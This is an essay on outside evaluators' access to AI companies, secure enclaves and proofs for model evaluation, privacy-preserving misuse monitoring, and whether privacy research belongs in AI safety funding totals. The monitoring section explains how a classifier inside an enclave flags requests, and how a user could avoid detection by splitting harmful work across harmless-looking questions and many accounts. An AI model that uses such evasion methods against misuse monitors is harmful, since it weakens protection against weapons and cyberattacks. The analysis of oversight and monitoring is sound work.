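Evaluators have gained much deeper access to AI companies in 2026 without using cryptography. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff at METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

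METR soon used this access to estimate, from internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. A pass-or-fail test could not have produced that judgment, which required people who could examine records and weigh explanations. For most oversight of a cooperative company, a contract is likely to be cheaper and more informative than secure computation.

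Contracts have weaknesses too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's reading of it. Proofs could eventually confirm specific figures without revealing the rest of the evidence, but it would be hard to turn a judgment about causes into a statement that can be proved.

Access also depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic reportedly refused to let the UK AI Security Institute test a model before its release in September 2026, while allowing similar American organizations to do so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An enclave might have made it easier for Anthropic to agree if the company was worried about leaks, but not if it objected for political reasons.

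Secure computation is therefore most useful where neither side would give the other's staff access. A government might have a classified test that it can't show to a company, or two rival states might want to check each other's models. These cases are rarer than ordinary audits, but they matter a lot for catastrophic risk.

### Who pays for the engineering

The enclave pilots needed engineers, lawyers and security reviewers more than new mathematics. General privacy grants don't reliably pay for that kind of work, and the pilots' main funder had AI risk in mind from the start. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits the foundation Coefficient Giving with supporting the work from early prototypes to the Gemini test. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year, $10.9 million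 grant from the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, under its program on risks from advanced AI. The grant is slightly larger than the NSF's combined awards to its ten practical privacy projects.

Private companies are also investing in proofs of inference. The startup Attestable announced $20 million in early funding in August 2026, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from universities and from StarkWare and Succinct, two companies that make proof systems for blockchains. This technology has a market unrelated to catastrophic risk, made up of customers who want to know which model answered them and blockchain users who want cheaper transactions.

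Public money still deserves some credit. Singapore's AI safety institute, which tested Gemini, grew out of a center that the government had funded partly to develop PETs. DARPA's SIEVE program supported zero-knowledge proofs before proofs for large language models were practical. But between a privacy grant and a safety test, someone has to adapt the method to a large model, get a developer to agree, write a good test, and pay for the security review. A funder who wants such tests would do better to pay for those steps directly than to hope they follow from general privacy research.

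### Private conversations and hidden misuse

Enclaves can also hide customers' conversations from the company that runs the model. A hospital or law firm might insist on this, and a terrorist might want it too. These companies read conversations, usually with the help of software, to find people who are using a model to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, and they may miss those people if they can't see the conversations.

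One partial solution is privacy-preserving monitoring, which puts the monitor inside the enclave. A classifier there could read each conversation, block a dangerous answer, and send the company a short alert. Attestation would let the company confirm that the classifier was running, and let customers confirm that nothing else left the enclave. Google's Private AI Compute, a service that processes personal data in protected hardware, may already work somewhat like this. A security review by NCC Group (2025) lists "AI Safety Modules" as part of the system, although it isn't clear from the name what they detect.

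A classifier can catch an obvious request, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. It has more trouble with someone who divides the work into harmless-looking questions and spreads them across many accounts. Investigators usually find such people by comparing accounts and reading the messages. An enclave could keep records across accounts for the same purpose, but customers would then lose some of the privacy they paid for.

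False alarms are another problem. Suppose that one conversation in a million is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of 100 million conversations, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Somebody has to read the flagged conversations to tell them apart. The company could tell customers in advance that it may do this, and about one harmless conversation in a thousand would then lose its privacy. That seems a reasonable condition for access to a model that could help with a biological weapon, though some customers would disagree.

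Homomorphic encryption makes monitoring harder still. The company's computers could run a classifier on the encrypted conversation, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the customer would have the key. The company could demand a zero-knowledge proof that the result was "harmless" before releasing an answer, but this would add more computation to a method already far too slow for large models. For now, the conflict between privacy and monitoring mainly concerns enclaves, and developers can reduce it by offering fully private access only to vetted customers or only for models without dangerous abilities.

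## The argument for leaving privacy grants out of AI safety totals

A common view is that totals of AI safety research should exclude privacy-preserving machine learning, and that most analysts already exclude it. The second claim is roughly true of counts of "AI safety" papers, but some of those analysts have no category for privacy, and others disapprove of the boundary they are recording. The one count that measures grant money includes privacy.

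### Who leaves privacy out

The clearest exclusion comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which does not count most research on privacy-preserving machine learning as AI safety research. ETO defines AI safety research as work that tries to make deployed AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. It calls this definition "broad by design", and the definition covers bias and explainability as well as alignment. CSET staff labeled research articles by hand, and ETO built software to imitate their judgments.

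The note appears under ETO's rule excluding work on producing a system's inputs responsibly, such as labeled data, unless the work directly affects how the deployed system performs or what harm it does. Privacy research seems to be excluded because it mostly concerns what goes into a model. The size of the harm can't be the reason, since ETO counts research on ordinary bias.

Other analysts leave privacy out without rejecting it. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want), but they warn that this is not a complete list of areas. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI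 into eleven categories, none of which is privacy. One category is unlearning, but they define it as making models worse at dangerous tasks, and only two papers fell into it.

Two larger counts put privacy under "AI ethics" instead. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers and listed "data privacy" among their ethics keywords. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to code 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Silva classed privacy-preserving learning as ethics and attacks that extract data from large language models as safety.

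Neither study defends the division. Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to work together. Silva adopts the narrow definition of safety found in AI companies' risk policies in order to criticize it for ignoring harm to Black communities. Roytburg and Miller are also not entirely consistent about privacy, since they cite VaultGemma, Google's differentially private model, as an example of AI security, which they describe as a field related to AI safety.

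In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early agenda, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) also chose to write about accidents rather than privacy, though they say they strongly support privacy research. They list privacy under "Related Problems in Safety" and cite Google's paper on training with differential privacy. The same list includes the misuse of AI to attack people, which is now central to discussions of catastrophic risk, so being listed there is weak evidence that a topic falls outside AI safety.

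On the other side, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) included privacy among the broad risks of widespread AI use, though the 2026 edition did not. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found privacy violations within two of its eight types of safety risk. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counted privacy grants as trustworthy AI. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes work by two CSET researchers, Toney and Probasco, who found 18 groups of papers on trustworthy AI, with privacy among the most prominent topics.

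| Source | What it covers | Where privacy goes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Research agenda on accidents | A related problem |
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 papers in eight groups | No category; list incomplete |
| ETO | About 30,000 articles over five years | Mostly excluded |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 company papers | No category |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 conference papers | Ethics |
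| Silva | 69,290 conference papers | Ethics, except extraction attacks on language models |
| Bengio and colleagues | Review of frontier risks | Dropped |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Review of AI risks | Included |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed | Included |
| Federation of American Scientists | 500 NSF grants | Included, as trustworthy AI |
| ETO, on Toney and Probasco | 29,858 articles over five years | Included, as trustworthy AI |

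Seven of the nine sources that call their subject AI safety leave privacy out or set it apart, while both counts of trustworthy AI include it. The label changes which articles are counted, even though ETO finds about 30,000 in five years under each heading.

The seven are not independent. Delaney and colleagues drew their categories partly from Toner and Acharya and from Amodei and colleagues. Toner and Acharya wrote for CSET, whose staff also helped ETO write its definition. Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys organized around the 2016 agenda. If that agenda had made privacy one of its main problems, several later counts might have included it.

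Nobody seems to have published a comparable count based on European, British or Chinese definitions. Toner and Acharya report European and Chinese papers separately, but only within their own three areas. A European count might well include privacy, since ELSA, the EU-funded network for safe AI, made privacy one of its three research programs.

### The argument

A list of who excludes privacy doesn't show that they are right. The case for exclusion has four premises:

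1. A grant counts as AI safety spending if its main aim is to prevent harmful behavior by AI systems. On a stricter version, the harm must also be large-scale.
2. Privacy grants mainly aim to protect the people in a dataset and to make data easier to share.
3. The harms they address are not catastrophic.
4. Their side benefits for safety are small, or would have come without them.

If all four premises are true, privacy grants don't belong in the total. What each premise has to establish depends on how the first one defines safety. If safety covers any harmful behavior by an AI system, a model that recites a patient's letter is a safety problem regardless of the scale of the harm. The case for exclusion then depends on the claim that most privacy grants are about something else. If safety covers only large-scale harm, the argument also has to show that lost privacy can't amount to a catastrophe.

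### Does AI safety cover every harm from AI?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the most developed case for a broad definition. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI, and they explicitly include privacy and surveillance.

They reject a definition limited to catastrophes partly because it would separate research that belongs together. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and topics such as robustness and interpretability have no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

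Their other objection is practical. People who want to reduce harm should compare projects by how much harm each would prevent, and a rule that admits only catastrophic risks eliminates some projects before anyone compares them. The rule also makes a project's classification depend on how the team describes it. Two teams could run similar experiments on today's models, and only the one that mentioned future catastrophes would count as doing safety research. This is a serious problem for counts of grants, because analysts often see little more than an abstract.

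This is a good case for a broad field, with shared conferences and a wide choice of expert advisers, but a weaker one for a single broad total. A funder comparing projects on their merits needs to know how much money already goes to reducing each kind of harm, which a figure combining medical privacy with biological weapons doesn't show. A broad total would also have to include research on the economic and environmental harms of AI.

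Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would get too little priority under their definition. They say that work on those risks will still get priority if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect it won't. Someone who thinks it will has even more reason to want a separate figure for catastrophic risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh support the broad definition with evidence about what researchers do. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and found that the largest group of papers, 110, dealt with noisy or unusual data. Only a few discussed existential risk directly. Two of the most-cited papers in their collection were about the kind of machine unlearning that deletes records.

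The review's search terms explain some of this breadth. A paper had to mention AI along with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in engineering. The review's map of frequent terms includes "smart grid" and "food safety". The search terms also included words such as "erase" and "delete", which would bring in papers on unlearning. The search would have missed a paper on differential privacy that used none of the three safety words, so the review can't show how much of safety research is about privacy.

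The search also ended on November 1, 2023, just before the number of papers on advanced AI rose sharply. In Silva's count, which uses a much narrower definition, 85% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2024 and 2025. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh show that "AI safety" has had a broad meaning, but the typical meaning may have narrowed since.

The broad and strict versions of the opening premise serve different purposes, so neither is simply correct. A government should use the broad version, and include much privacy research, if it wants to know what it spends on harm from AI, but it needs the strict version to know what it spends on catastrophic risk. It should put "catastrophic" in the title of the strict table so that nobody mistakes it for the broad one.

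### What privacy grants are for

Most of the ten projects in the NSF's practical privacy program fit the claim that privacy grants aim to protect people in datasets and ease data sharing. But the team that audits medical models for leaks studies what a finished model does, as did the researchers who extracted phone numbers from GPT-2. If a chatbot gives a stranger someone's home address, that is harmful AI behavior in the ordinary sense.

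The premise therefore holds for most privacy grants, but not all. Defenders of exclusion can allow for the exceptions by judging each grant separately. ETO's wording already permits this, because it excludes only "most" privacy-preserving machine learning, and a leak from a deployed model seems to be the kind of side effect its definition covers.

Stated aims can also be misleading, which is a harder problem. Researchers write abstracts to suit the call for proposals. An analyst who relied on official descriptions might have counted the NSF's privacy program as safety spending in 2024 and as industrial policy a year later, though the techniques had hardly changed.

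Analysts could count grants by their expected effects instead of their aims. A project to train models across hospitals would then get some credit if it produced software that inspectors later used. But effects are much harder to estimate, and people sometimes want to know about aims. An accidental benefit from a hospital project is no evidence that a government takes catastrophic risk seriously, though it counts as much as an intended benefit in an estimate of how much protection the public is getting.

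### Surveillance and permanent power

The claim that privacy harms aren't catastrophic seems right if the typical harm is a leaked medical record. The *International AI Safety Report* found no evidence, as of early 2025, of widespread privacy violations associated with general-purpose AI. But the worst harm from lost privacy may be political. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2023 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that lists state surveillance among the catastrophic risks of AI, alongside terrorism and autonomous warfare.

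The argument starts from the number of people surveillance requires. A government that can read everyone's messages can find its opponents before they organize, but in the past it needed people to do the reading. If an officer can read 1,000 messages a day, a country whose citizens send a billion messages a day would need a million officers. Language models could do the same job with far fewer people. The same system could also use cameras and location records.

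Some people class surveillance with far deadlier events because a regime that used such tools well might become almost impossible to remove. Survivors of a pandemic can eventually rebuild, but people under a permanent dictatorship might never get the chance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, writing about democracy, make the related point that permanent political disempowerment would be a larger version of harms researchers already study. California's definition of catastrophe would exclude all of this because it covers only deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident.

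This objection defeats the premise as a general statement, because some losses of privacy could contribute to a catastrophe. It does much less to show that typical privacy grants would prevent one. The techniques differ in how much they would get in the way of a hostile government:

- **Differential privacy** protects people when an organization publishes results or models. A government that already holds the raw records can read them directly.
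- **Federated learning** can keep a company from building a central archive of, say, everything people type on their phones. A government then can't seize that archive. It could still order the company to change the software so that it sends the data.
- **Encryption with keys that only users hold** offers the most protection, because a company that can't read the messages can't hand them over. The government has to break into individual phones or force people to give up their keys.

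The same research could also aid surveillance. If the law forbids the police and the tax office to pool their files, secure computation could let them find everyone who appears in both sets without either agency seeing the other's full records. That is better for privacy than merging the files, but it might also persuade a court or legislature to allow a search it would otherwise have blocked. Federated learning could also train a face recognition system on footage from cameras in many cities as easily as it trains a medical model.

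Research on surveillance is also a very small part of the privacy literature. Silva found 949 papers mainly about privacy and only 27 mainly about surveillance and policing. Some of the 949 may help limit surveillance without using the word, and conference papers are an imperfect guide to grants. Still, going by these figures, the political argument seems to support a few projects much better than the whole category. An analyst could reasonably count a grant for messaging that governments can't read and exclude one for sharing traffic data.

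Dismissing privacy harms as too small also faces a more basic objection. Silva argues that the line between a catastrophe and mere "bias" depends on whose suffering people take seriously. Many separate harms to one community can add up to more than a single disaster, yet safety policies don't treat the total as a catastrophe. Something similar could be true of privacy if thousands of people lost jobs or insurance because models exposed their illnesses.

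Adding up harms this way is sensible, but a funder that takes both separate harms and single disasters seriously may still want its totals to show how much it spends on each, because the two usually need different remedies. A hospital can learn from one leak how to prevent the next, and it can compensate the victims, but a pandemic that would kill most of the population has to be prevented the first time.

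### Credit for tools that safety researchers use

The last premise is that privacy research's side benefits for safety are small or would have come anyway. The best counterexamples are unlearning and tools for checking models. A technique from a privacy paper became the core of one of the more promising ways to suppress dangerous knowledge in models, and software first written for federated learning helped outsiders test a Google model without revealing their questions.

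To decide how much credit this earns, an analyst could multiply two estimates for each dollar of privacy funding. One is the chance that safety work will use the result. The other is the chance that the result would not have existed in time without the grant. If the first is 20% and the second is 50%, and a result is as useful as one from a direct safety grant, then

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

so each privacy dollar is worth ten cents of safety funding. These numbers are only examples. The second is probably below 50% for work that companies would pay for anyway, and could be higher for proofs about training. The analyst should also subtract something for grants that make dangerous work easier to hide.

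A supporter of privacy funding might reply that rare successes are easy to miss in an average. If one privacy grant in 20 produced a tool as valuable as ten safety grants, the average privacy grant would be worth half a safety grant. Research often works this way, and nobody can identify the successful grant in advance.

But the same reply would apply to many other fields. Better chips, ordinary cryptography and even statistics may one day help prevent an AI catastrophe, and nobody counts the entire budgets of those fields as AI safety funding. ETO deals with this by requiring a direct connection to safety. It says that a new training method that makes AI more accurate probably wouldn't count, even though it may indirectly make AI more reliable. An analyst who makes an exception for privacy needs evidence that its safety benefits are unusually large. The evidence from unlearning and secure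 computation shows that the benefits are real, but not that they are larger than those of cryptography in general.

### Five grants under three sets of rules

Definitions are easier to compare when they have to decide particular cases. Suppose a government makes five grants of $1 million each. Delaney and colleagues designed their categories for company papers, so using them on grants stretches them a little. The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat the five:

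| Grant | Federation of American Scientists | ETO | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals train a diagnostic model without sharing records | Yes, as privacy | No | No |
| A census office adds noise to its published tables | No | No | No |
| Researchers test whether a chatbot reveals personal data | Yes, as privacy | Probably | No |
| Researchers remove knowledge of biological weapons from a model | Probably, as robustness and safety | Yes | Yes, as unlearning |
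| Cryptographers prove how much computing power a training run used | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| **Total, if "probably" counts and "unclear" doesn't** | **$3 million** | **$2 million** | **$1 million** |

The hospital grant's classification would depend on its description. If the abstract focused on better diagnosis, FAS might have called the grant an application of AI, with privacy as a secondary aim, which would exclude it from the main total.

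All three would leave out the census grant because it doesn't involve AI. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would exclude it, since it doesn't address any harm from an AI system. But a count of all spending on privacy-enhancing technologies would include it, so an analyst can't copy that total into a table of AI spending.

The rules split most evenly on the chatbot test. ETO counts the testing of deployed AI systems, which includes this search for a harmful output. Delaney and colleagues count only research that helps developers avoid large-scale accidents or misuse, so they would exclude a test for something as small as a leaked address. They would presumably count the work as a safety evaluation if the same researchers used the same method to look for a nerve gas recipe. Silva would count either project as safety, because both extract training data from a large language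 model.

The weapons grant is the only one that all three would probably include, though it fits awkwardly into FAS's categories. The FAS robustness category covers models that fail in unfamiliar situations or under attack, and a model that gives accurate advice about anthrax hasn't failed in that sense. An FAS analyst would probably still put the grant there, because the category also has "safety" in its name and no other category fits better.

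Proofs of computing power fit these criteria worst, although they could help governments check compliance with an agreement to limit dangerous AI. FAS has no category for accountability or verification. An analyst might file such a grant under privacy if its abstract mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, but the total would then include it for the wrong reason. ETO mentions governance but counts only work that bears directly on how a deployed system behaves, and these proofs concern training. Delaney and colleagues call technical work that supports governance potentially valuable but exclude it from their scope.

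So a rule that excludes privacy grants by topic could remove the proofs along with the hospital model. An analyst concerned with catastrophic risk would do better to pick the few relevant grants by hand. Here those are the weapons grant and the proofs, which total $2 million. None of the three sets of rules clearly selects just those two.

### What exclusion does to the totals

The treatment of privacy changes the FAS total a great deal. By 2022 privacy made up about 6 points of a trustworthy AI share of 10% to 15%, so removing it would cut the total by

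6 / 15 = 40% to 6 / 10 = 60%.

With about $800 million a year for AI research, the results are:

| How privacy counts | If trustworthy AI gets 10% | If trustworthy AI gets 15% |
|---|---|---|
| In full | $80 million | $120 million |
| At a tenth | $36.8 million | $76.8 million |
| Not at all | $32 million | $72 million |

Counting privacy grants at a tenth of their value reduces their $48 million to $4.8 million, which is little different from leaving them out. Whether to count them in full therefore matters much more than the precise weight, since using 5% or 15% instead would make little difference.

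A low weight also makes the total less sensitive to sampling error. Estimates of privacy funding in 2022 range from about $10 million to $130 million. This adds $120 million of uncertainty to the total if privacy is counted in full, but only $12 million if it is counted at a tenth.

Excluding privacy grants could also change the apparent trend. Suppose trustworthy AI received 12% of the money in both 2018 and 2022, while privacy grew from 1% to 6%. Without privacy, the total falls from 11% to 6%, or by nearly half. One decision about definitions would then determine whether the NSF appeared to have kept up its support for trustworthy AI or cut it sharply. FAS found no such fall in the other three areas, so this is probably an effect of small samples, but a critic could easily quote it as a fact.

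Counts of papers change less. Adding Silva's 949 privacy papers to the 2,182 safety papers would raise the total by 43%, and privacy would make up 30% of the new total. Even without privacy, analysts disagree widely about which papers count as safety. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of the matching papers as safety, but Silva's method put only 27% of these in that class and moved most of the others to reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where 81% of the papers stayed in the same class.

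This disagreement points to a weakness in excluding only privacy. If privacy grants fail a strict test, many of the remaining grants probably fail it too. FAS's own example of a robustness grant is about image recognition, and its example for interpretability is about software that scores résumés. Suppose an analyst counted robustness and interpretability at a quarter of their value, privacy at a tenth and fairness at zero. Using the FAS shares of 6%, 2%, 6% and 2%, the total would be

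0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0 × 2 = 2.6%,

or about $21 million instead of $128 million. Privacy would still be 23% of it. These weights are also invented, but they show that an analyst who takes out privacy and leaves everything else at full value can still greatly overstate spending on catastrophic risk.

### Who could set a weight

FAS has already faced the problem of partly relevant grants. In its wider share of about 18%, it includes grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim and counts each grant in full, even if only a small part of the work concerned trustworthiness. If grants with trustworthy AI as a main aim make up 12.5%, counting half the money in the secondary-aim grants would give about 15%.

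Governments use weights like this in other areas. The European Union, for example, counts items in its budget as 0%, 40% or 100% climate spending. The weights are crude but public, so critics can recalculate the total with different ones.

The funding agency has the most information about how a grant bears on AI safety, because its staff can read the full proposal, while FAS had only titles and abstracts. But an agency that wants credit for taking AI risk seriously has a reason to choose generous weights, and applicants have a reason to want them. FAS suggests that the NSF could ask all applicants for AI funding to explain how their projects contribute to trustworthy AI, and tell reviewers to favor projects that do. That might improve some projects, but it would also teach applicants to write convincingly about safety.

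An outside panel would be more credible, especially if it included privacy researchers and people who work on catastrophic risk. The panel could rate a random sample of grants without knowing which agency paid for them, then publish its ratings. It should expect disagreement. Silva had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was a main goal of each paper or a side note. They agreed on 85% of papers, but most papers passed, so much of that agreement could be chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.46. A measure less affected by lopsided answers gave 0.79.

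People seem to agree more easily on a paper's subject. In Roytburg and Miller's study, two readers agreed on 111 of 120 decisions about whether a paper belonged in a collection on AI ethics and safety. The comparison is loose because one test used software and the other used people, but it suggests that a panel could reliably identify privacy grants and would have more trouble deciding how much each one contributes to safety.

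A panel could also wait ten years and check which grants produced something that safety researchers used. This would replace some guesses with evidence, but too late to guide current budgets, and the panel still wouldn't know what would have happened without the grants.

Until someone does this work, analysts can report privacy funding on a separate line and give the total with and without it. They should list the few privacy grants that bear directly on dangerous models, such as work on removing weapons knowledge or checking training runs, so that readers can add those back. This adds one row to a table and doesn't require anyone to agree on a definition of AI safety.
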